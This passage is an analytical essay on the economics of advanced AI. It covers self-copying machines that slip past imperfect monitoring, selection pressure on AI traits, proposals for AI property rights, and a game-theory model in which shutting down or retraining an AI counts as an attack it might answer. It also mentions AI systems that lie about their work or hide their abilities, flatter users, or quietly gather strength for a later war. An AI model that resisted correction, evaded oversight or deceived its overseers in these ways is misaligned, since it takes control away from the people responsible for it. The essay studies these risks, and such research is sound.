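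## Competition among AI systems that can copy themselves

In Korinek's model, people lose land and energy to AI agents because the agents keep multiplying. Competition could also change what the agents are like. If one design copies itself faster than another, it will eventually become more common, even if people prefer the other.

Economists usually expect competition to benefit people. If a bakery makes bread that nobody wants, it closes, and its flour and ovens go to a bakery that makes better bread. This works even if all the bakers are selfish, which is a reason to think it could work with selfish AI systems too.

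### What competitive markets promise

According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market produces an efficient outcome, meaning that no other way of producing and sharing things would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. An efficient outcome can still be terrible for most people. If one family owns all the land and everyone else goes hungry, the outcome may well be efficient, because feeding the others would leave the family with less.

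The theorem holds only if everything people care about has a price, no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, and nobody harms others without paying for it, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. People also have to know what they want and buy it.

AI agents that shop for people put this last condition at risk. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's mistakes can distort production as well as leave its owner with the wrong goods, because producers use prices to judge what people want. Unrelated mistakes roughly cancel out across a million agents, but if all the agents share a bias towards one brand of coffee, its price rises as though people wanted it more, and farmers plant more of it.

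Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, sets out the conditions that, added to the usual ones, are enough to prove that a market with AI agents is efficient. Agents must choose what their owners would choose, or a charge must correct for the difference. Nobody may change what other people believe or want unless they pay for doing so or the law governs it. Buyers must be able to check the quality and origin of what they buy, and society must have settled beforehand whose welfare counts. If any of these conditions fails, the market may still be efficient, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

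Perrier also derives a limit on how much an agent can cost its owner when its valuations differ from hers. If the agent values every basket of goods within $5 of what she does, she loses at most $10, because the agent could overrate the basket it picks by $5 and underrate a better one by $5. But the theorem assumes a fixed set of market participants, so it doesn't cover AI systems that copy themselves.

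### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether markets can hold back AI systems that put too much of the economy's output into making more of themselves. Their model has machines, a fixed supply of electricity, and a consumption good, which we can call bread. Human consumption is

C = F(H, E) − H

where F is total output, H is the number of machines, E is the electricity they use, and the H subtracted at the end is the output that goes into replacing the machines.

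Each machine runs software with a single setting, h. It builds h new machines first and turns the rest of its output into bread, and every new machine gets a copy of its software. Machines last for one generation, so each has to build one replacement. Suppose a machine with a normal supply of electricity produces three units of output. A machine with the intended setting, h equal to 1, makes one machine and two units of bread. A machine with h equal to 1.01, perhaps because of a copying error, makes slightly more machines and slightly less bread.

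If buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves, prices can stop deviant machines from spreading. Machines with h above 1 sell for nothing, so a firm that has one loses money if it supplies enough electricity to build more than one copy. But this works only if buyers pay less for deviant machines. If deviant machines sell for the same price as honest ones, and that price is also the price of the bread they displace, firms don't care which they make, and the deviant machines spread even though buyers can identify them.

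If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine gets the same amount of electricity. Machines that make a little less bread and more machines can then take over any population that still makes bread, because a hundred of them become 101 while a hundred honest machines stay at a hundred. The only stable outcome, one that a few machines with different software can't disrupt, is an economy in which machines make only machines. So many machines then share the electricity that each can only just replace itself, and human consumption is zero.

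One would expect good but imperfect information to give a result somewhere in between. To test this, Ely and Szentes let buyers see a reading of how many machines a new machine's parent built, plus a random error of at most a in either direction. If a is 0.1, honest machines produce readings between 0.9 and 1.1, and anything above 1.1 exposes a deviant. Even if people destroy all the copies of every machine they expose, a deviant's numbers change in each generation by the factor

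growth = h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x. Suppose small errors are more likely than large ones, and that the likelihood falls steadily to zero at 0.1. The formula then gives these results:

| Extra machines built | Chance of exposure | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 |

A machine that builds 5% extra dies out, but one that builds 1% extra spreads, because its advantage is a fifth as large while its chance of being detected is only a twenty-fifth as large. A small deviation is detected only if the error in the reading is very close to its maximum, and errors that large are rare. The risk therefore shrinks much faster than the advantage as deviations get smaller. More accurate readings don't prevent this, because a small enough deviation can still spread. So even with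 nearly perfect information, the only stable outcome is again zero human consumption.

This proof holds only if large errors are rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that built 1% extra would be exposed 5% of the time and would die out. The proof also doesn't establish how fast deviants spread. In the table's example, no deviant can gain more than about 0.5% per generation, so its numbers take at least about 140 generations to double. That is 700 years if a generation lasts five years, or about five years if it lasts two weeks.

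Every machine in this economy has an owner. Consumers own the firms and the electricity, and people can unplug any machine. The machines don't steal and have no desires. Yet in the stable outcome both machines and electricity sell for nothing, so people own the whole economy but earn nothing from it. Ownership alone doesn't protect people if owners can't tell what their machines are doing.

Owners in the model cannot go back to the original software, as real owners can. A real company can keep a master copy and check whether each new copy matches it exactly, so simple copying errors are a minor threat. The model fits better when AI systems train or design new ones, because then there is no original to compare them with. Ely and Szentes mention the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example.

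### Could better contracts stop them?

The economist Tyler Cowen commented on an early draft in October 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. He was pleased that someone had finally modeled such claims, and he suggested several changes to the model.

He would drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both the machines and the electricity doubles output. If costs rose as machines multiplied, the machines would find it harder to keep copying themselves. But costs already rise in the model, because the supply of electricity is fixed and each extra machine leaves less for the others. Higher costs would limit the number of machines but affect honest and deviant machines alike, so they probably wouldn't change which kind takes over.

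His request for richer contracts between people and machines is more promising. As he read the draft, people could only destroy a deviant machine if they detected it. In the 2024 version, prices can depend on the readings, but buyers treat all readings in the normal range alike because they expect the machines there to be honest. Suppose people instead scrapped the machines with the highest 1% of readings in every generation, whether or not they seemed honest. In the table's example, machines that build 1% extra would then decline by about 1% per generation relative to honest ones, and those that build 0.1% extra would also decline relative to honest ones.

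Monitoring can work if people are willing to scrap some honest machines. But a firm has no reason to scrap a machine it believes to be honest, so someone would have to require every firm to do so. Cowen was thinking of contracts that give machines an incentive to behave well, but these machines can't respond to incentives because each follows a fixed setting. An unowned agent that keeps its earnings might respond. Even then, a contract would limit selection only if agents that ignored it ended up with fewer copies.

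Cowen also suggested that deviant machines might spread at the expense of other machines rather than people. Much software already competes this way. When a firm replaces one accounting program with another, the new program spreads without leaving anyone with less food.

### Wild or domesticated?

This model's idea of a stable outcome comes from biology, which some researchers apply to AI more directly. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, his argument starts from three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more offspring than others. AI systems meet all three. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and he thinks these systems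 will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morals. This could happen fast because AI generations can be very short.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions. People have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. The result of selection depends on who does the selecting. At present developers decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so AI is domesticated in the same sense as dogs. Competition needn't change that if customers and regulators want safety. Airlines, for example, compete hard for passengers, and flying has become much safer.

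Those who compare AI development to domestication accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and could develop AI systems to kill. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them but points to another danger. It argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even flattering, which could confirm people in unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

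Boudry and Friederich answer the common objection that nobody understands how AI systems work inside by noting that breeders succeeded for centuries without knowing any genetics. But a breeder can see whether a dog bites, while the machines that spread in Ely and Szentes's model differ from honest ones by too little for anyone to notice. Boudry and Friederich also say they know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Ely and Szentes's model comes close to providing such a reason, at least where AI systems produce their own successors and nobody imposes a strict enough rule.

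This disagreement mostly disappears for unowned agents. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its breeding, so an unowned agent that spends its earnings on copies of itself is more like a farm animal that has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time. They would expect such systems, after many generations, to seek dominance and resist being switched off.

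Customers would still have some influence, since an agent that does bad work earns nothing, but they see only the work. Suppose two unowned agents translate equally well, and each copy of either agent makes a monthly profit equal to a tenth of the cost of a new copy. The first agent spends its profit on copies, and the second spends it on projects of its own. If there is enough work for all of them, after three years there are about 31 copies of the first agent for every one of the second. Customers did not choose this outcome and could not have told from the translations which agent was copying itself.

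Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent AI systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a similar possibility, but predicts that the traits of future systems will depend on which earlier systems succeeded in designing and spreading their descendants. Planning doesn't remove selection, because agents that plan to have few descendants will pass their traits on to few future systems.

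An experiment gives some support to the worry about selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and the population developed undesirable traits that the researchers hadn't directly rewarded. The researchers had built the selection into the market, so the result shows that selection can produce such traits, but not how strong the effect would be in a real economy.

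The outlook is better if AI systems depend on people. In Lo and Zhao's model, some systems give up resources to serve people while others put everything into copying themselves. Selection can favour a mixture, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind alone. People have to direct their help to the systems that serve them, or the others get it without serving anyone. If people do this too inaccurately, selection eliminates the helpful systems. Above a minimum level of accuracy, some helpful systems can survive despite people's mistakes, whereas in Ely and Szentes's model any imperfection is fatal.

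### Many AI systems instead of one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that competition among many AI systems could turn out badly even if it prevented any single one from taking over. Like Korinek, he thinks the number of digital minds could grow until each earns only its running cost. Minds that spent time on anything unproductive would then lose out to minds that didn't. If consciousness or enjoyment didn't help with the work, competition might eliminate them, leaving an extremely productive economy with nobody in it to benefit.

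This argument is more speculative than the others, because nobody knows whether consciousness requires extra resources or whether AI systems will have it. Like Hanson, Bostrom recognises that people could become very rich in such an economy if they kept their capital.

### Redistribution when agents can copy themselves

If AI agents have a welfare of their own, efficiency is even less of a guarantee that people will do well. In Perrier's version of the first welfare theorem, an AI system's gains count only if society has given it the status of something whose welfare counts. An unowned agent that makes its own economic decisions fits most naturally into a category with that status. An economy in which such agents had nearly everything and people were destitute could then be efficient.

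The second welfare theorem offers a remedy for outcomes that are efficient but unfair. Under further conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to the market. For example, it could give everyone enough land to live on and still have the benefits of competition.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Perrier (2026) shows that the standard proof needs seven conditions once some AI systems are too capable for institutions to check and control. One condition concerns copying. Suppose a government divides $2,000 equally among ten villagers and ten unowned agents, and one agent then makes 80 copies of itself. If every copy has an equal claim, the villagers' share falls from half to a tenth. If the copies have to share the original's $100, the villagers keep their half, but someone must decide which agents count as copies.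 The theorem therefore needs rules about which agents count as copies and what they can claim, unless copying doesn't affect the outcome or the price of copying accounts for its effect.

Other conditions concern people directly. The law has to protect rights whose loss money can't make up for. An AI system also mustn't be able to change what people want after they receive their share but before they spend it. If a pensioner gets enough to live on and an AI system then persuades her to want something else, the redistribution no longer achieves what the government intended.

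These conditions apply to one method of proof, so redistribution might work even if some of them failed. Perrier also relies on the hypothesis that advanced AI systems may have several sets of preferences and switch between them. The classical theorem already requires that the government can move wealth around freely, and this may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. The government would have to tax agents that have no owner to bill and that could be running in another country within minutes.

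## Owned and unowned AI labour compared

If people owned the AI agents, as the law provides today, they would get all the income from AI labour without having to tax the agents. Salib and Goldstein think human ownership would leave most people poorer in the long run. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they argue that an economy in which AI agents keep their earnings would grow so much faster that people would end up with more, even with a smaller share of the output.

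Salib and Goldstein write about future AI systems that can think and plan as well as people and are partly "misaligned", meaning that they sometimes pursue goals people don't want. Such systems are property under present law and can't refuse work, which Salib and Goldstein compare with serfdom and slavery. They want to end this by giving AI systems private law rights, including protection from anyone who threatens or harms a system to force it to work.

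### Why free labour might produce more

Forced labour has often made owners rich, but Salib and Goldstein think it makes everyone else poorer, in four ways. The first is that workers who can't keep what they produce do as little as they can get away with. They say an AI agent with its own goals would work harder if it could spend the proceeds on those goals.

They make a similar point about innovation. An invention by an unfree worker belongs to the owner, so the worker has little reason to invent. Owners may not want inventions either. Slaveholders in the American South opposed machines that would have reduced the demand for slaves. This matters for AI because economic models predict explosive growth if AI systems do research and only modest growth if they don't. But AI companies make money by selling better AI than their rivals, so they have a much stronger interest in new technology than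 slaveholders had.

The third problem is that unfree workers end up in the wrong jobs. Free workers tend to move to better-paid work, which is usually also more valuable to society. Salib and Goldstein doubt that OpenAI would let its best models work as researchers for its competitor Anthropic. They also worry that agents without wages can't tell where they would be most useful, so an AI Einstein might spend its time answering customer complaints. The worry about competitors is stronger, because owners can compare prices even if their agents earn no wages. If a laboratory offers $500 an hour and a call centre offers $5, the owner has an obvious reason to choose the laboratory.

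Finally, an agent with no legal standing can't bind itself by a contract or pay damages, so the law can't hold it to account directly and can influence it only by making a person or company liable. But unowned agents could be harder to hold to account than owned ones. An owner usually has money to pay damages, while an unowned agent may have none, or may have given its savings to a copy of itself before the case reaches court.

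### The historical evidence

Salib and Goldstein's main example is Russia, which freed its serfs in 1861. They report that abolition raised industrial output by between 39% and 86%, and total output by nearly 18%. These figures come from the economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, who compared provinces with many serfs and provinces with few, before and after the reform. In 1858, serfs made up 0.1% of the rural population in Arkhangelsk and 83% in Mogilev.

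In the working paper *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017) estimate that abolition raised industrial output by 48% in an average province. They estimate that it raised the grain harvest per unit of seed by 16.5%, as much as it would otherwise have risen in about 39 years. This is strong evidence that serfdom held Russia back, because the method accounts for each province's own trend.

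Serfdom held Russia back because a landlord who saw a serf bring in a good harvest could demand more the next year, so the serf was better off without one. This problem, which economists call the ratchet effect, is just as relevant to AI. Emancipation fixed the serfs' payments. It raised farm productivity in most provinces, where landlords had been unable to commit to leaving payments alone, but had no measurable effect where landlords could credibly promise to do so. The owner of an AI agent might likewise get the extra effort by promising it a fixed share of its earnings, without setting it free.

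A land reform after emancipation gave the land to village communes. Many communes regularly redistributed it among households, so peasants had little reason to improve their plots. The reform cancelled nearly half of the gain in farm productivity from emancipation.

The other two examples are weaker. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist János Kornai for the finding that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. Nobody owned the East German workers, and they earned wages, so the comparison is better evidence about central planning than about forced labour. It would be evidence against having a government tell every AI agent where to work, but much weaker evidence against letting companies rent out agents in a competitive market.

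They also report that the 3% of Soviet farmland in private hands produced 40% to 60% of the country's food. That is too high for farm output as a whole. In *Foreword*, an introduction to a study of Soviet private farming, Grossman reports that private producers accounted for 30% of output by value in the late 1960s, including about 40% of meat, milk and vegetables and over 60% of potatoes and eggs. By some estimates, they used about 40% of all farm labour earlier in that decade. If both figures are roughly right, an hour of work on a private plot produced about a third less than an hour on a state or collective farm, probably because people on the plots had hardly any machinery. The plots show that people put a lot of work into land when they can keep the harvest, but not that an hour of free labour produces more.

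Some of the evidence points the other way. Markevich and Zhuravskaya note that output per person fell sharply in the American South after slavery ended, and that the region's economy then stagnated for generations. Haiti was the richest colony in the Americas under slavery and lost that position after independence. Markevich and Zhuravskaya add that coercion can in theory make people work harder than wages do.

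### When the freed workers are someone else

None of this makes slavery or serfdom look better, because slaves and serfs were people, and their freedom matters more than cotton or grain. But Salib and Goldstein's argument is about how freeing AI agents would affect everyone else, and the historical evidence is much less useful on that question.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate that men from private estates who were born after emancipation grew 1.35 centimetres taller than those born before it, a sign that they had eaten better as children. Almost all of them were the children of former serfs. If AI agents took the place of the serfs, that gain would go to the agents. To learn what people might gain, we'd want to know how emancipation affected Russians who had never been serfs or owned them, such as a shopkeeper in Moscow. Higher industrial output probably helped the shopkeeper by making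 goods cheaper, but total output is a poor measure of that benefit because it includes everything the former serfs now kept.

Output fell in the American South after emancipation partly because freed people chose to work fewer hours, which made them better off. Freed AI agents might also work less, which would benefit them but not the people who hire them.

### Would an AI agent work harder for pay?

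AI developers shape an agent's goals through training, whereas landlords did not choose what their serfs wanted. Developers may be able to train an agent to work hard without pay. OpenAI estimates that its coding agents, which did not have to be paid, improved steeply during 2026.

Salib and Goldstein answer that nobody knows how to train these goals reliably, and that today's systems sometimes lie about what they have done or hide what they can do. An agent with other goals might do careless work whenever it expected nobody to check. Salib and Goldstein don't think owners could make up for unreliable training with surveillance and threats, which they expect to be harder and more expensive with AI than with people.

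Paying the agent doesn't entirely solve this. A customer who can't tell good legal advice from bad won't pay more for the good advice, just as a developer who can't tell them apart can't reward it in training. Pay has a clearer advantage when results take a long time. A developer can't easily train an agent on a shop's profits over five years, because each attempt would take five years. An agent that owned the shop and wanted the money would have a reason to look after the business throughout that time.

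In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett makes a related proposal to grant AI agents some legal freedoms, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. He favours this mainly because agents with lawful ways to get what they want would have less reason to deceive or fight people. He expects agents to start asking for legal freedoms while they are still too weak to take power by force. He would still keep some controls on AI.

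Barnett thinks this would cost people very little if giving AI systems the right goals turns out to be easy, because an agent that shared people's goals could donate its income to them. That's true, but such an agent would presumably also work hard without pay. Agents that make an effort only if paid would keep the money. So the agents whose effort would increase most with pay are also the ones that would cost people the most.

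One commenter on Barnett's proposal asked why, if people could train an AI system not to want to start a pandemic, they couldn't also train it not to want property. Barnett replied that his argument doesn't depend on training. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would still avoid theft and fraud if getting caught meant losing the chance to make more of them. This is a reasonable answer about crime, but it leaves open the question of pay. Owners get the agent's effort without paying for it if training works well, and if training works badly, the agent may well want things that money can't buy or that people would never agree to sell.

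### How long people would have to wait

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would reduce people's share of output at any given time, because some of it would go to the agents. They argue that faster growth would eventually make up for this. In their example, agents consume half of all resources, and people are better off once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been with owned agents.

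The time this takes is

t = −ln(1 − s) / d

where s is the share of output that the agents keep and d is the extra growth per year, so that one percentage point is 0.01. When s is one half, the top of the fraction is ln 2, or about 0.69. These are the waiting times for several shares:

| Share that agents keep | One point of extra growth a year | Five points of extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
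| 25% | 29 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 69 years | 14 years |
| 90% | 230 years | 46 years |
| 99% | 461 years | 92 years |

With one point of extra growth and a half share, people's income would take 69 years to catch up with what it would have been with owned agents. A woman who is 40 when the agents become free would be 109 by then. If we add up each year's loss or gain as a percentage of income with owned agents, the later gains cancel the earlier losses only after about 126 years, or 25 years with five points of extra growth.

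The calculation assumes that freeing the agents makes the economy grow faster every year, but it may instead raise output only once. If it raised output by 18%, which is Salib and Goldstein's figure for Russia, and the agents kept half, people would have 59% of what they would have had with owned agents, and they would never catch up. With a single gain of that size, people would be no worse off only if the agents kept about 15% of output or less.

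The Russian evidence doesn't clearly favour either assumption. Markevich and Zhuravskaya calculate that Russia would have been about 50% richer by 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820 instead of 1861, but they stress that this rests on important assumptions. If the 41 extra years of freedom would have done this by speeding up growth, they would have added about one percentage point a year, which matches the slow column of the table. But most of the increase in height came with the first generation born after emancipation, which looks more like a single improvement. In the published version, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) describe the result as a partial catch-up, and the extra growth from catching up eventually ends.

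An AI share that keeps rising is a more serious problem. Suppose unowned agents start with half of output, and people's share then shrinks by 2% a year. If the economy grows five percentage points a year faster than it would with owned agents, people's income grows only about three points faster. They then take 23 years to catch up with what they would have earned with owned agents, compared with 14 years if their share stayed at half. If the economy grows only one point faster, people fall further behind every year.

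The agents' share of wealth could rise just because they save more. Say agents and people start with equal wealth, and the agents' wealth grows by 7% a year while people's grows by 4%. People would own about 19% of the total after 50 years and between 5% and 6% after a century. They'd still be getting richer, so the loss is relative. Whether they would also be poorer than if they had owned the agents depends on whether their wealth would then have grown by more than 4% a year, which we can't infer from the growth of the whole economy.

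A reader asked on the forum LessWrong whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that this depends on whether people remain better at producing some goods, or at least keep a comparative advantage in them. They also mentioned cost disease, the tendency for services that are hard to automate to take up more of people's spending as manufactured goods become cheaper. This would help people as long as there was valuable work that AI couldn't do. If AI could do it all, people's share would depend mostly on what they owned.

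### If people own the agents

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) describes an economy in which machines can do all the work and people own the machines. Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds little, and owners who kept buying hammers would lower the return on hammers and raise wages. If robots can use the hammers, this no longer happens, and owners can keep accumulating wealth without making workers scarce.

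In an earlier model, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) linked automation to the distribution of wealth as well as wages. They were trying to explain why incomes in the bottom half of the US population had stagnated for forty years while those at the top rose sharply.

Share ownership is a better guide than total wealth to who would benefit from automation. Poorer Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their homes, and an ordinary house doesn't produce anything an AI economy needs. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%.

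Now suppose that all income comes from shares divided in this way, and that the average person receives $1,000 a day. The second column of figures shows what happens if agents keep half of the same output and everyone's income falls in proportion:

| Group, by wealth | Share of stocks | Average daily income if people own the agents | If the agents keep half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $54,000 | $27,000 |
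| Next 9% | 39% | $4,333 | $2,167 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $150 | $75 |
| Poorest half | 1% | $20 | $10 |

The richest owners lose by far the most if the agents keep half of all income. Someone in the richest 1% loses $27,000 a day, while someone in the poorest half loses $10. But someone in the poorest half gets only $20 a day even when people own the agents, and might well be unable to live on that. Redistribution is worth more to the poorest half than their shares are. A tenth of all income, divided equally, would give each person $100 a day if people owned the agents, but only $50 if the agents kept half and the government couldn't tax them. Salib and Goldstein say governments could tax rich AI systems just as they tax rich people.

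Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to keep widening. The fastest-growing companies often stay private, which shuts out small investors, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New entrepreneurs sometimes become richer than old wealthy families today, but once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, rich families can own those systems and pass them on. They suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how for their low-paid workers to use.

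The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that wages would fall to zero as a share of income. For that to happen, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or the return on new machines must stay high forever, however many are built. Rapid progress makes the second condition hard to meet because it makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year or nobody will build it. He thinks owners' share of income might rise to 70% or 80% and then stop.

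This is a fair objection to the most extreme version of the forecast, though it's less comforting for people without capital, who would share the remaining 20% or 30% with every other worker. Albrecht also describes labour as worthless when machines are perfect substitutes for it, but in Restrepo's model workers in that position still earn the value of the computing power that would replace them.

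Zvi's blog post *Dos Capital* makes a more basic objection, that Trammell and Patel ask how people will divide the wealth among themselves but assume that people will go on owning it. Zvi expects AI systems to end up with all the capital if they have property rights, since they would be the best investors. He also cites the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects people's share to fall to roughly zero. A comment on Trammell and Patel's essay gives one reason: fast technical change creates new kinds of assets, which AI systems will understand better than people do. If so, people could lose much of their wealth through bad investments even if every AI agent still had an owner.

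Zvi is less worried than Trammell and Patel about inequality between people. He would happily live in a world where someone else owned a galaxy if he were a thousand times richer than he is now and ageing had ended. In the table's terms, he cares whether the poorest half get enough to live well on, not how many times more the top 1% receive. His main reservation is that great wealth can buy political power.

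This essay also directly conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's post. Trammell and Patel think society could redistribute far more once machines do the work, because it would no longer need to reward anyone for hard work or enterprise. Salib and Goldstein think the machines would need that reward. Zvi takes a position in between, and says robots might work just as hard under heavy taxes but towards different ends, because someone still has to direct them. If Trammell and Patel are right about effort, freeing the agents reduces people's income and gets them little in return.

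### What developers would build

AI developers spend money on training before they earn anything, and today they can recover it because they own the systems they train. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving developers a share of what their freed systems earn. Suppose an agent earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. If the developer took 40% of the difference, it would get $19.60 and the agent would keep $29.40. A higher share would give developers more reason to build agents, but it would weaken the incentive to work hard that freeing the agents was meant to create.

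This only works while there is a profit to share. If copying drives the price of AI labour down to its running cost, no profit is left, and neither a 40% share nor owning the agents would pay for the training. Under both arrangements, developers need either some protection from cheap copies or a steady lead over their competitors.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive proposes that agents repay their training costs voluntarily. Companies would then have to train systems that wanted to repay them, which he thinks would give them a stronger commercial reason to solve the problem of misaligned goals. It would certainly give them a reason to make agents loyal, but the loyalty a company would most readily want is loyalty to itself. An agent that freely gave all its earnings to the company that trained it would be legally unowned, but the money would still go to the same shareholders.

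## Whether AI agents would go on respecting human property

If AI agents do most of the work, most people will have to live on land, shares and savings, whether or not the agents have owners. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that if property rights are secure, modest savings could let many of a saver's descendants survive among much richer neighbours. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century. But if there is a 1% chance each year that someone confiscates the money, the family has only a 37% chance of still having it after 100 years.

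Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she mostly needs neighbours who obey a law that protects her savings, whatever else they value. He thinks people could prosper if robots kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* comes to accept this view only in part, and criticises Hanson for offering little explanation. Salib and Goldstein have since argued that AI systems would keep the peace in order to trade with people, and Guive has argued that each system would want its own property to be safe.

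### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model people and AI systems as two players using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their model, the AI systems have some goals that people don't share and could either win or lose a fight with people. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so a company that switches off or retrains an AI system counts as attacking it.

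| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative. If people don't attack, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people do attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. The AI systems therefore do better by attacking whatever people do, and people likewise do better by attacking whatever the AI systems do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

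Salib and Goldstein think that present law would give an AI system that wanted to survive a reason to act against people in general. Because AI systems are property, a company can switch off one whose goals overlap 40% with its own and replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%, and the police and courts would take the company's side. Threatening to punish the system would do little to deter it, since it already expects the company to switch it off.

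The prisoner's dilemma matters only where training has partly failed, because an agent that wants exactly what its owner wants has no reason to fight. Salib and Goldstein also accept that other starting games are possible, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why a right not to be harmed isn't enough

Suppose a law forbids people to delete AI systems or change their goals, but still lets companies make them work. In the model, an AI system that obeys now gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and the people who exploit it get 3,500 instead of 5,000. With these payoffs the result is peace, because the AI system would get only 1,000 by fighting and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

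But it fails if the numbers are slightly different. If a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to divide. The AI system needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the system to leaving it alone, so no division satisfies both.

People also give something up for as long as they honour the right, so AI systems would have good reason to doubt that people would keep their word. Their doubt would grow if people expected AI to become stronger and wanted to attack while they still could. A contract not to fight would not solve the problem, because if one side destroyed the other, there would be nobody left to bring a lawsuit, and perhaps no court to hear it.

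### How far repeated trade helps

Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI agent might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and then make another deal the next day. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have won with a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would gain more from peace than from war if the law let AI systems make contracts and keep what they earn.

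This sum treats a deal in the distant future as worth as much as a deal today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that's true only up to a point. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so the value must fall by less than 0.06% from each deal to the next. If it falls by 0.1%, the whole series is worth 3,000, and adding more deals can't bring it to 5,000.

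How strict the 0.06% limit is depends on how often the two sides trade. With one deal a day it comes to about 20% a year, which even a fairly impatient agent could meet, but with one deal a year almost nobody would be patient enough. The condition is easier to judge without the invented numbers. If an agent values next year's income 5% less than this year's, it does better by trading with people than by attacking them only if a year's trade brings in more than 5% of what it could gain from an attack. If there is also a 10% chance each year that people will run out of things to sell, the trade has to bring in more than 14.5%.

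The model may understate the payoff from peace. In the original game, each side had 3,000 from leaving the other alone. That amount disappears when trade begins, though traders presumably keep what they already own. If we add it back, trade has to make up only the remaining 2,000, which takes 667 deals, and each deal can lose up to 0.15% of its value.

A known end date would threaten peace more than impatience would. If both sides were certain that people would have nothing to sell after 2060, both would attack in the last round, when a deal is worth 3 and an attack 5,000. Each side can foresee this and would rather attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the present. Salib and Goldstein note that peace depends on the game having no fixed number of rounds. It would therefore help people if nobody could predict when human work would lose its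 value.

Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, both sides might still attack. If people are about to attack, an agent gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so it should fight too. To be better off trading, an agent must be at least 91% sure that people won't attack if peaceful trade is worth 5,100, 50% sure if it is worth 6,000, and about 17% sure if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the large rewards of trade to lead both sides towards peace. In one of the standard tests they cite, each player chooses as if the opponent were equally likely to attack or trade. By that test, they are right only if trade is worth more than 6,000.

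Rights aren't enough without trust, so Salib and Goldstein suggest granting them early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. This would help build trust because people would be giving up something they could have kept. But an agent might trade peacefully for years and spend the profits on becoming strong enough to win a war with almost no losses. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make people less safe in that case.

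### The evidence that trade keeps the peace

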